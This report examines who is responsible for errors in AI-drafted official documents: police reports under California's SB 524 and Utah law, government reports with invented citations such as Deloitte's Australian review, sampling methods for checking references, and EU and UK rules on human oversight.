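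Discarding a draft from Axon's Draft One is comparable, up to a point, to discarding a draft in a word processor. Courts have managed without officers' discarded drafts, and lawyers can still check many statements against the body camera recording. But an officer using a word processor writes every version herself, whereas Draft One gives her text she did not write. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that there are therefore two records, one from Axon and one from the officer.

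At 500 words each, the first drafts of all 3,000 Palm Beach reports would take up about nine megabytes, less than a minute of typical body camera video, so storage is not an obstacle to keeping them. Disclosing them would be a burden, because a defence lawyer could question an officer about every harmless change of wording. However, the drafts would create this work only because they could help the defence.

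### What each record can prove

Suppose a report on a traffic stop contains the invented sentence "Mr Reed said he had been drinking before he drove," but on the recording Reed says he had not. The table shows what a court would learn as the department adds more to the record.

| Record | What it contains in this case | What the court can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Final report and recording | The false sentence and Reed's denial | The sentence is false, but the model or an officer could have written it |
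| Disclosure | A line stating that AI helped to write the report | AI wrote some of the report, but perhaps not this sentence |
| Log of use | Officer Hall requested a draft at 10:14 pm and signed at 10:31 pm | Hall used the tool and signed within 17 minutes |
| First AI draft | "Mr Reed said he had not been drinking before he drove." | The model got it right, and the error came later |
| Edit log | Sergeant Price deleted "not" at 9:05 the next morning | Price introduced the error after Hall had signed |

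If the first draft had already contained the false sentence, the model would have introduced the error, and the edit log would show that nobody corrected it. The log would not show whether Hall had read the sentence and missed the error or had never read it. It also could not show whether Price deleted the "not" deliberately, so assigning blame requires other evidence.

The first draft can also show what someone took out. If the model recorded Reed's denial and Hall deleted it, the final report might contain no false sentence but would leave out a fact that helps Reed. His lawyer would find the deletion by comparing two pages of text, but without the first draft might have to go through the whole recording.

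If a department keeps only the first AI draft, an officer can be blamed for the model's error. Suppose Hall finds the first draft too short and asks for another, and the model makes the mistake about drinking in the second. The false sentence won't be in the saved draft, so it will look like Hall's own addition.

A complete edit record would therefore contain:

- the recording and its transcript, so that a reader can tell whether the software misheard a word or the model misreported it
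- every AI draft, with the time, the model version and the settings
- every change, with the name of the person who made it and the time
- the signed report

It should also mark any planted errors. Otherwise a lawyer who reads the first draft two years later may mistake a planted error, such as the time loop, for one of the model's own.

### California's SB 524

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on October 10, 2025, according to KVPR (2025), a public radio station in Fresno, where police use Draft One. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 524*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The law has four main requirements:

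1. **Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The notice can go on each page or in the body of the text.
2. **Signature.** The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that she reviewed it and that its facts are "true and correct".
3. **First draft.** The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. The law defines this as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so a version that the officer has already edited will not do.
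4. **Audit trail.** The department must record who used AI to create the report and which video and audio footage went into it, if any.

An AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat the model's words as something the officer said and later changed. This addresses part of Axon's concern about disclosure.

An earlier version of the bill, the March 26 text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB524* (2025), would have required departments to keep every draft and the software to retain every change and identify who made it. By June, the bill required departments to keep only the first draft, and the audit trail no longer covered editors. The California Senate Rules Committee's September analysis, *SB 524* (2025), notes that Assembly amendments narrowed the audit trail.

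The final law also made the department responsible for keeping the audit trail, while earlier versions had required the software to keep it. So if a program deletes drafts, the department that uses it breaks the law, not the company that sold it.

Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* tells its readers, many of them police officers, that the law requires departments to record who edited a report. That requirement was in the March version but not in the enacted law. In Mr Reed's example, a California court would have the first four records in the table but not the edit log. The court would know that somebody removed "not" after the model wrote the sentence, but not who did, and Hall's signature would wrongly suggest that it was Hall.

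This gap may rarely matter. If only one officer works on a report, comparing the first draft with the final version shows what she changed. The edit log matters when a supervisor or second officer also edits the text, or when the officer generates more than one draft.

The EFF, which supported the bill, welcomed the first-draft rule because it would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see who wrote which parts. A department could also compare the first draft with the final report to calculate an edit rate for each officer. Outsiders mostly can't do this because California exempts police narratives from public records requests.

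The law's definition of AI covers systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An officer who types notes into ChatGPT and asks for a report arguably falls outside it, which is close to what the federal agent in Chicago did. The law also sets no penalty for losing a draft and does not stop prosecutors from using a report that breaks the rules.

In July 2025 the EFF concluded that Draft One, as Axon had designed it, could not comply with the bill. It is unclear whether Axon has since changed the product for California. A department that uses it there needs either a version that saves the first draft or another way to save the text before the officer edits it.

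### Utah and the bills of 2026

Utah's law came earlier and requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect that May, requires a disclaimer on any police record created with the help of generative AI. The record's author must also certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy.

| | California, March 2025 bill | California, enacted law | Utah, enacted law |
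|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes, naming the program | Yes, naming the program | Yes |
| What the officer certifies | Nothing | She reviewed the report and its facts are true | She read and reviewed the report for accuracy |
| Drafts kept | All | First AI draft | None |
| Changes recorded | All, with the editor's name | None | None |
| User and footage recorded | Yes | Yes | No |

Officers in California vouch for the facts in a report when they sign it, while officers in Utah certify only that they reviewed it. A Utah officer who signs a false report can therefore truthfully say that she reviewed it and missed the error. Under Utah's law, the court in Mr Reed's example would have the disclosure and Hall's certification, but nothing to show where the false sentence came from.

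A February version of the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police departments to publish which safeguards they used in their report-drafting software, such as a minimum amount of editing or planted errors, and whether officers could switch them off. It would not have required departments to keep drafts. The bill passed the Senate 28–0 but did not become law, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

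Other states have chosen different approaches. CNA (2026), a research organisation, compared the AI rules affecting police in four states. It describes California's as aimed at report writing, while Texas has emphasised transparency and due process. At the end of November, New York lawmakers were still considering how much oversight police AI needs, Wooten (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*.

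### Time saved and report quality

The best evidence doesn't support the main selling point of these tools, which is that they save time. Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Draft One, published in 2024, and found no measurable difference in how long officers took to write reports. The Assembly committee called it the only randomised trial of the claim. Adams told WXYZ that the tool produced drafts quickly, but officers then had to verify them and correct mistakes. A study of another tool found that it added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to the Oregon branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the technology.

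Officers often report that AI does save them time. A sergeant in Heber City said it was saving him six to eight hours a week. Tangermann, in *Cops Forced to Explain Why AI Generated Police Report Claimed Officer Transformed*, attributes this saving to Draft One, while Sims attributes it to Code Four, a rival tool the department was also testing. Such estimates are weaker evidence than a trial, because officers may remember how fast the draft appeared and forget the time they spent correcting it. However, the trial is now two years old and can't rule out savings from newer versions. The EFF found that results varied even within one department, so they may also depend on the officer.

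There is less evidence on quality. Another University of South Carolina study compared AI-assisted reports with reports officers wrote themselves. WXYZ reports that the AI-assisted ones used more advanced words, which does not make them more accurate. Fradella and White, criminologists at Arizona State University, conclude from the research that the tools can introduce errors even when officers review the drafts.

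A department could find out whether its faster officers miss more of the model's errors, but only if it keeps the drafts.

### How prosecutors and police have responded

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse to accept police narratives written with the help of AI. They wrote in a memo that they do not fear the technology and hope to rely on such reports in the near future. In Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, prosecutor Kym Worthy has urged departments to be "cautious and restrained". Before California required disclosure, the district attorney in Santa Clara County suggested that police disclose their use of Draft One.

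Police forces that use the tool stress that the officer remains in charge. A captain in Dearborn Heights, Michigan, told WXYZ that a report drafted with AI is still the officer's report. Eric Hawkins, the police commissioner in Warren, accepted that AI was writing most of the text there but said officers had to attest that it represented their own view of what happened. In Fresno, where the pilot covered only misdemeanours, deputy chief Rob Beckwith called the draft "nothing more than a template", according to Engadget's *ACLU highlights the rise of AI-generated police reports*.

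The ACLU's main objection is that reading an AI draft may alter an officer's memory, which would remain a problem even if officers corrected every draft. It therefore wants officers to write down what they remember before they read the draft. Hiding an AI's mark from an examiner until she has given her own serves the same purpose. Departments could require a short written account first and keep it with the draft, though this would use up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

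Some police leaders have decided against the tools. Elvin Barren, the chief in Southfield, Michigan, wants officers to write from their own recollection. San Diego's police department told its officers in December 2025, after SB 524 passed, that it did not authorise any AI tool for writing reports. These bans and King County's refusal are hard to enforce where officers can use a general chatbot on their own, because the finished report may show no sign of it.

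## Government reports with false references

Signs of AI can be easier to find in a policy report than in a police report, because any reader can check whether a cited book exists. In 2025 and 2026, readers found false references in reports written by or for public bodies in Australia, Canada, South Africa and the European Union. Looking up every reference before publication would have exposed the invented works, but not necessarily a real article cited for a claim it does not support. The best documented case also contains an error of this second kind.

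### The errors in Deloitte's report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework's IT system automates penalties, mostly payment suspensions, for jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. Deloitte had to check whether the system worked as the law and the department's policy required.

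The department published the report on August 14, 2025. Eight days later a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about four of its sources. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, said he had alerted the media to fabricated references, according to Newser's *Australia Paid Deloitte $290K for a Report. There's an AI Issue* (2025). The journalist's list is among the documents that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released under freedom of information law:

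- Two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. She had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law. The report cited one of the invented books on five different pages and the other on a sixth.
- An article by Carolyn Adams in the *University of New South Wales Law Journal*, with a volume number and page numbers, that did not appear to exist.
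- A real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title. Deloitte's report used it to support advice on the modular design of the IT system. According to the journalist, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In that case, Deanna Amato sued the Commonwealth of Australia over "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

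### How the errors got in

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of September 2, which the Department of Finance (2025) has released. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool, hosted on the department's systems, to analyse computer code. At the end of the review, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to shorten an existing summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations. The team classed both tasks as publishing work. It gave the AI its full list of sources and its draft citations, and told it to complete the citations according to a style guide.

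Both tasks can introduce errors, even though the team had already collected the facts. When a citation lacks a title or a page number, a model may supply a plausible one instead of leaving the gap. The completed citation looks better than the draft but is harder to check, because the next reader can no longer see that something was missing.

Both tasks were also easy to check. A person could have checked the finished citations against the source list and questioned any work not on it. They could also have compared the short case summary with the longer one and searched the judgment for the quotation.

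Deloitte said in its letter that staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but did not identify them all. It gave no numbers, so the share of errors they caught is unknown. Its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, went further in a formal apology on October 14, writing that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm's training required staff to compare citations with their sources, so the two accounts are compatible if somebody read the citations but skipped that comparison.

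The letter does not fully explain the Carney reference. A formatting tool can get a title wrong, but it doesn't normally select which article to cite for a sentence. Perhaps the model picked the article while filling a gap. Or perhaps somebody at Deloitte had already cited it for a sentence it did not support, which would be a bigger error than the AI's wrong title. The draft citations that went into the tool would show which happened, but the letter does not include them.

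The department had little time to catch these errors. On July 1 an official proposed that the department send its final edits by the end of the next day and that Deloitte review them on July 3, according to emails in another release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The report, which ran to at least 88 pages, is dated July 4. Officials may have read earlier drafts, but the AI work on the citations came near the end.

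### What Deloitte corrected and disclosed

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a second review. On September 26 the firm sent the department a new version with corrected footnotes and reference list, a revised Amato summary, and edits for clarity. It also sent copies with the changes marked, labelled "Not for distribution". The department can use these to compare the July and September versions, but not to see what the AI had changed before July.

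Accounts of the number of errors differ. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations at first described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" on the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025). Region (2025), a Canberra news site, wrote that the new version of the report removed more than a dozen errors. By November, a further review had found 59 potentially inaccurate references, according to a summary of the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* (2025). The concerns put to Deloitte included non-existent laws and a misnamed judge.

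The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later replaced the September version too. The current notice on its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page says it did so on February 3, 2026, "to address identified corrections". Deloitte's risk office had checked the September version while the press was covering the case, but it evidently still needed correction.

Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings and recommendations, and the department stood by the findings. This is plausible for conclusions that rest on the analysis of the code, but less convincing for sentences that cited the invented books. An editor can delete such a sentence or look for a real source that says the same thing. Deloitte's list of changes mentions no deleted claims. A source found afterwards may well support the sentence, but the sentence was not originally based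 on it.

Deloitte was slow to tell the employment department that AI was involved. Its staff apologised at once for the errors but described them as poorly transcribed citations. The firm then told the finance department, which oversees government contracts, that it had informed the employment department of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had not, and asked the firm to correct the statement in writing. Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI.

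In the corrected report, Deloitte added a description of the AI tool that had analysed the code, with the department's consent. But neither Deloitte's list of changes nor the correction notice that Region quotes mentions the AI tools that had worked on the citations, so a reader could conclude that AI had helped only with the code.

### What Deloitte repaid

On September 8 Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including tax. She said that the payment depended on a final report that met professional standards, and that Deloitte had not followed its policy on disclosing AI use. The State Bar of California had no such quality standard to invoke against the contractor that drafted its exam questions.

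The finance department told a Senate hearing on October 8 that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is about 22% of the fee. The Greens are an opposition party that wanted the full fee refunded, but their figure matches the amount in Rishniw's letter.

The news site iAfrica reports a much larger refund of $290,000 out of the $440,000, or about two-thirds. This figure probably comes from a mix-up of currencies. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) gives the whole contract's value as A$439,000, or US$290,000, and Newser also gives $290,000 as the price the government paid.

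In December officials said they could seek more money from Deloitte, on top of the refund, if they found that it had breached the code of conduct for government suppliers, according to a press article reposted by the blog amediadragon (2025). The finance department had also written to every federal agency that had engaged the firm. An anonymous source said the partner responsible for Deloitte's report, whom the article does not name, was "retiring" from the partnership.

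The finance department admitted that it had learned of the errors from the media. It called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling" but did not call it unethical. The distinction mattered to the Greens because they had proposed a law to bar unethical suppliers from government work for up to five years.

### The age-assurance trial and its disputed errors

Deloitte attributed its false citations to AI, but the contractor in a second Australian case, the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), blamed human error. The government had paid A$3.48 million for a trial of technologies that check the age of internet users, and ACCS, a British organisation, ran the trial and wrote the report. In 2025 the communications minister, Anika Wells, published the results in support of a ban on social media for children under 16. Most of the report describes ACCS's own tests, but one chapter covers emerging technologies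 and relies on academic papers. The bibliography is in a separate volume, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part K*.

In 2026 a submission to a Senate inquiry pointed out at least two citations that appeared to be invented by AI in a report on Australia's social media ban for children. The Guardian then found six citations with errors in the chapter on emerging technologies, according to the Czech article *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (Týden, 2026). Some gave a DOI, the permanent identifier of an academic paper, that led to no paper or to a different one. Others had the wrong combination of author, journal and year.

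ACCS first denied using AI at all. Later it said it had used ChatGPT to rewrite and shorten some paragraphs, but not to generate content or citations. It maintained that it had always checked that its references were genuine and relevant.

In Biometric Update's *Australian age assurance regulator a step closer to stronger investigatory powers*, Tony Allen, who runs ACCS, said that only three citations were in question. One had an incorrect DOI, one named the wrong author, and one had an incomplete link. He called these "merely human errors" and said that all the cited reports were real.

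Allen may be right about all three. People do mistype DOIs. But a model that shortens a paragraph can also change a digit in a reference, so a wrong DOI alone doesn't show whether a person or a model introduced the error. The AI use that ACCS admits to could have caused the same errors.

Biometric Update adds that The Guardian found four citations that named ChatGPT as their source, probably because ChatGPT puts its name in the links it provides. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI had no part in the citations. The four references may still be real, because ChatGPT can link to real papers. An author who follows such a link and reads the paper has checked the reference properly.

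Searching for the paper's title can help narrow down the cause. If the paper exists and only its DOI is wrong, a slip by a person or a model is a reasonable explanation. If no search finds the paper, a person or a model invented it. To tell which of them made a slip, an investigator would need the paragraphs from before and after ChatGPT rewrote them. Whoever introduced the errors, ACCS missed them, although it says it checked every reference.

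Senator Fatima Payman, an opponent of the ban, wants an apology and a refund. ACCS claimed that the links worked when it delivered the report and changed afterwards, but Payman says her own investigation disproved this. The government described the errors as a "handful" in 26 pages of citations. According to Allen, the government accepts his explanation and plans no further action, and ACCS will add a correction to the report.

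### Cases in South Africa, Europe and Canada

In April 2026, South Africa published a draft national policy on AI and withdrew it the same month. AI invented at least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography, according to a letter from the civil rights group Article One that iAfrica cites, and the news site News24 found that several of the journals did not exist. Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without properly verifying them. He promised "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance", so he held the checkers accountable as well as the writers. According to iAfrica, this was the first time a government had formally withdrawn an official document over AI hallucinations.

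The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources invented by AI. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect. Chiara Gallese, who researches AI law, blamed the agency's process more than its staff's skill, because the agency had no compulsory verification step and no clear rule on the use of AI.

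In Canada, Deloitte used generative AI in a 526-page report on health care for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador. The report cost $1.2 million, according to iAfrica, which doesn't specify the currency. In November 2025, The Independent, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the report contained false citations, and Deloitte corrected and reissued it. iAfrica says the Canadian government has since changed its tender terms to make bidders disclose every intended use of AI, and that the government can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. A rule like this would have required Deloitte to disclose the citation work in Australia, which it did only after the errors came out.

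In May 2025, a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again commission cited studies that did not exist. The Washington Post found links in it that contained "oaicite", a marker associated with ChatGPT. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", though reformatting cannot fix a reference to a study that does not exist. A revised version appeared within hours.

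### How many references to check

Outsiders exposed the errors in these reports after publication. An official could look for such errors before publication by opening a random sample of the references. The number she should open depends on whether she wants to find out if the list has a problem or to remove every false reference.

Suppose she opens 26 of the 67 sources in the South African draft, six of which are false. She finds none of the six only if all of them are among the 41 that she leaves unopened. The chance of that is:

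(41 ÷ 67) × (40 ÷ 66) × (39 ÷ 65) × (38 ÷ 64) × (37 ÷ 63) × (36 ÷ 62) = 4.5%

So she has a 95.5% chance of coming across at least one. With 25 sources, the chance would be just under 95%. The table shows the same calculation for the ENISA report.

| | South African draft policy | ENISA report |
|---|---|---|
| References | 67 | 492 |
| Known to be bad | 6 (9%) | 26 (5%) |
| Chance that a sample of 10 includes a bad one | 64% | 42% |
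| Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one | 26 | 53 |
| Bad references in that sample, on average | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| References to open to be sure of removing every bad one | 67 | 492 |

The ENISA report has seven times as many references as the South African draft, but a reviewer would need to check only twice as many to have the same chance of finding a false one. Checking just ten references in the South African draft would have taken the official less than an hour and given a better than even chance of discovering the problem.

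Checking a sample works well because even one invented source is a strong warning. An official who finds a cited book that does not exist knows that nobody looked it up, so she has good reason to check all the other references or send the report back. An exam board learns little from a single wrong mark in a sample, since every marker makes mistakes.

Checking a sample of sources, like checking a sample of exam marks, corrects few of the errors. Opening 26 of the policy's 67 sources would leave about four of the six false ones in the published version. Even if the official opened 66, there would be a 9% chance that the one she skipped was false. If she skipped one footnote in the ENISA report, the chance would be 5.3%, so she would have to open all 492 to be 95% sure of removing every bad one.

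She also has to choose the sample at random. The errors The Guardian found in the age-assurance report were in one chapter, and a checker who started at the beginning and stopped after 26 references might never have reached it. Counting cited works instead of footnotes can save time, because one work may appear in many footnotes. Deloitte's report attributed two non-existent books to Burton Crawford and cited them on six pages, but two searches would have exposed both.

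If confirming that a work exists takes three minutes, an assumed but realistic figure, checking all 67 sources would take about three and a half hours and checking all 492 footnotes about 25 hours. Software can do part of this by looking up DOIs and comparing the registered title and author with those in the reference. It is less useful for laws, court cases and older government reports, many of which have no DOI. A person has to search for those before concluding that they were invented.

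### Whether the source supports the claim

A reference to a real work can still be wrong. The title may be slightly different, or the link may lead elsewhere. Even when these details are correct, the work may not support the sentence that cites it. Looking up the work is enough to find the first two faults, but finding the third requires reading it.

The Carney reference shows how checking the details can make matters worse. An editor who looks up the issue of the *Journal of Social Security Law* will find that Carney did publish an article in it, and will correct the title. The next reader then has less reason to doubt the reference, because every detail is accurate. But if the journalist was right about the article, the sentence about modular design still has no support and could mislead a minister, even though the editor's change would be counted as a fixed error.

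Reading the relevant passage takes longer than a search. At 15 minutes per reference, the 67 sources would take about 17 hours and the 492 footnotes about 123 hours, or three working weeks. A department that can't spare the time could have someone confirm that every work exists, then read the sources behind the recommendations and legal conclusions, because officials act on those claims. Checking a random sample of the other references would show how often the sources fail to support the text.

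Writers can shorten the checking by recording the passage they relied on for each sentence. The checker then has to find only that passage in the source and compare it with the claim. She still has to open the source, because a model can invent passages as easily as titles. Deloitte's report gave page numbers for the two nonexistent books, and its quotation from the Amato judgment was also invented.

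## Who is responsible when model and editor errors are mixed

Deloitte blamed AI tools for the false references in its Australian report but admitted that its own review had failed. To say who was responsible for them, we have to establish where each error began, who could have caught it, who approved the result, and who must put it right for the people affected.

A single error can involve four parties in different ways. Suppose a social worker visits an elderly woman, Mrs Lane, and AI software drafts the care assessment from a recording. Mrs Lane says she fell twice this winter, but the draft and the final assessment both say once. The model introduced the error. The social worker could have caught it if she had time to check the recording. Her manager approved the assessment, and the council that employs them both has to correct it and reconsider how much care Mrs Lane needs.

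The council should correct the error without waiting for an investigation. Mrs Lane needs the right care whether the model or a social worker left out one of her falls, and she can't find out which of them did. Knowing the source of the error helps prevent the next one. If the model miscounts falls, the council should change the software, but if social workers do, it should look at their training and workload.

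### Tracing errors through three texts

An investigator needs the source, the AI draft and the final version. In Mrs Lane's case, the source is the recording and the letters on her file. The investigator can then work in five steps:

1. Before she reads the draft, she goes through the source and lists every fact that could affect the decision.
2. She looks for each fact in the final version, which reveals omissions and altered facts.
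3. She looks for each statement in the final version in the source, which reveals additions.
4. Wherever the two disagree, she checks what the AI draft had at that point.
5. She compares important facts with independent records, because the source may be wrong too.

The remaining errors fall into four kinds. Source errors existed before the model ran. Missed model errors appear in both the draft and the final version. Wrongly corrected model errors are passages that the model got wrong and the editor changed but did not fix. Editor-introduced errors are absent from the draft.

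Suppose Mrs Lane's assessment contains ten errors:

| | Source | AI draft | Final assessment | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor's letter gives a dose of 50 mg (the pharmacy supplies 5 mg) | 50 mg | 50 mg | Source |
| 2 | Daughter dates a hospital stay to March (hospital records show May) | March | March | Source |
| 3 | Two falls this winter | One fall | One fall | Model, missed |
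| 4 | Cannot cook safely | Nothing about cooking | Nothing about cooking | Model, missed |
| 5 | A neighbour calls on Sundays | Calls daily | Calls daily | Model, missed |
| 6 | Uses a walking frame | Walks unaided | Walks unaided | Model, missed |
| 7 | Carer comes three times a week | Three times a day | Once a day | Model, wrongly corrected |
| 8 | Allergic to penicillin | Allergic to aspirin | No known allergies | Model, wrongly corrected |
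| 9 | Sleeps downstairs | Sleeps downstairs | Sleeps upstairs | Editor |
| 10 | Does not want to move to a care home | Does not want to move | Wants to move | Editor |

The model contributed to six of the ten errors and the social worker to eight, because she missed four, botched two and added two. The council could truthfully blame the model for 60% of the errors or the social worker for 80%, but both contributed to some of the same errors, so the blame can't be divided from either figure alone.

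Error 8 shows why the wrongly corrected errors need their own category. Without the model's mistake, the social worker would have had nothing to correct, but her correction removed even the hint that Mrs Lane has an allergy.

Suppose the social worker also corrected 12 other model errors. The model then made 18 errors in all, and she caught 67% of them.

#### If the council did not keep the draft

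Without the draft, the investigator can still find all ten errors. She can also assign the first two to the source, because the final assessment agrees with it there. But she can't tell who made errors 3 to 10, because in each one the assessment contradicts the recording. The model could have made anywhere from none to all eight of them.

The 12 repairs disappear as well, so a social worker who repaired 12 errors and one who repaired none would leave the same file.

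If the draft were kept but the recording deleted, the investigator would see 16 changes between the draft and the final assessment, but could not tell the 12 repairs from the four changes that left or made an error. She would also miss errors 3 to 6, because the draft and the final assessment agree there. Even with the recording, she would learn where an error entered but not why.

### What the EU AI Act requires

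The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those for certain uses in education, public benefits, law enforcement, asylum and the courts. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and a company can't avoid the label just by adding a human reviewer. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the label.

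Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include time, though a reviewer with too little time arguably lacks support. Deployers of high-risk systems for the listed uses must also generally tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

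These duties do not apply yet. A regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same. A ministry that adopts a tool in November 2027 could use it for nearly three years before the duties apply.

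#### Whether a draft or summary is high-risk

Providers can exempt a system with a listed use if it only performs a minor task, such as preparing for an assessment, and doesn't profile people. The European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly. A tool that finds the relevant law for a benefits official can qualify, but not one that recommends an outcome or evaluates the case. This seems to rule out an exemption for AI that marks exams.

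The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page classes tools that produce neutral interview summaries for the file as preparatory, so they can qualify for the exemption. They lose it if they assess credibility, link the applicant's statements to the law, or add anything the statements did not contain. An EU ministry with a tool like the Home Office's could probably claim the exemption, and would then have no duty under the Act to tell applicants about the tool.

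The exemption is too generous to summaries. A preparatory task is supposed to have very little effect on the assessment that follows, but a summary that omits an arrest can affect it as much as a credibility score can. It is also unclear whether a system keeps the exemption when its model invents something the applicant never said. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, and an occasional invention probably would not end it, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do.

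Another exemption covers tools that detect anomalies in completed human decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grading, so it would apply to software that looks for harsh examiners. But the tool must not propose a new assessment, so a system that marks every answer and compares its marks with the examiner's might not qualify. The guidelines are still a draft and, as the European Commission notes, will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

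### Automated decisions in data protection law

Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's status under the AI Act, but it can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

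A draft is not normally a decision. However, in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An AI mark that an examiner approves without reading it looks similar. A summary is less similar because it doesn't point to an outcome.

The UK had the same rule until February 5, 2026, when the relevant part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful" and only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (automated evaluation of someone's characteristics). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful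 human involvement.

If a significant decision fails the test, the organisation must inform the person and let them comment on the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions. Asylum and care decisions usually use such data, but exam marking usually doesn't. Data protection law might therefore let an exam board automate marking with these safeguards, but Ofqual's ban on AI as sole marker would still apply.

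The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the bill removes the right to meaningful human involvement in significant decisions unless those decisions use sensitive data. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The UK's data protection regulator opened a consultation on updated guidance in March 2026.

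For police, the Act covers only decisions with adverse effects. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then be meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision. The intelligence services face an even weaker test, under which a decision counts as automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as automated if an official could have opened the file but never did.

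The table applies both sets of rules to the kinds of AI output in the earlier cases, assuming a public body in the EU or UK had used that output. The entries are interpretations, not settled law.

| AI output | High-risk under the EU AI Act? | A decision under data protection rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Exam mark | Yes, because it evaluates learning | Yes, if nobody meaningfully reviews it |
| Exam question | Probably not, because it evaluates nobody | No |
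| Asylum interview summary | Exempt if neutral | Not normally, because the caseworker decides |
| Draft care assessment | Yes, if it evaluates eligibility for public care | Only if staff adopt its conclusions without real review |
| Draft police report | Probably not, unless it judges the reliability of evidence | Not normally, though it can influence a decision to charge |
| Consultation themes or policy report | No | No, because it decides nobody's individual case |

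LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local government technology office, says human review must be more than a token gesture. Even genuine review leaves errors. Mrs Lane's assessment contains ten, although her social worker checked the draft, changed it and made the decision herself. Because of the social worker's involvement, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply. Mrs Lane can still complain to the council and ask it to correct inaccurate data about her, but she has to know what the assessment says to do so.

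### The signer, the institution and the vendor

The best reason to hold the signer responsible is that someone affected by an official document needs to be able to find a person who vouched for it. The signer is often the last person who can stop an error and may be the only one with both the draft and the source. If she could always blame the software, her signature would show only that she had handled the document.

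The High Court in London took a similar view of lawyers in June 2025, in two cases, Ayinde and Al-Haroun, where lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. It held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work. The judges also called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, so they did not treat the problem as one for individual lawyers alone. The cases concerned lawyers' own submissions, and a lawyer can usually turn down work more easily than a caseworker can.

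The institution has more control over the conditions of review. It chooses the tool, sets the number of cases, and decides whether to keep the drafts. It can measure errors across thousands of cases, and it benefits from any time saved. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, Sill (2026) argues for enforceable accountability for agencies' and their vendors' use of AI.

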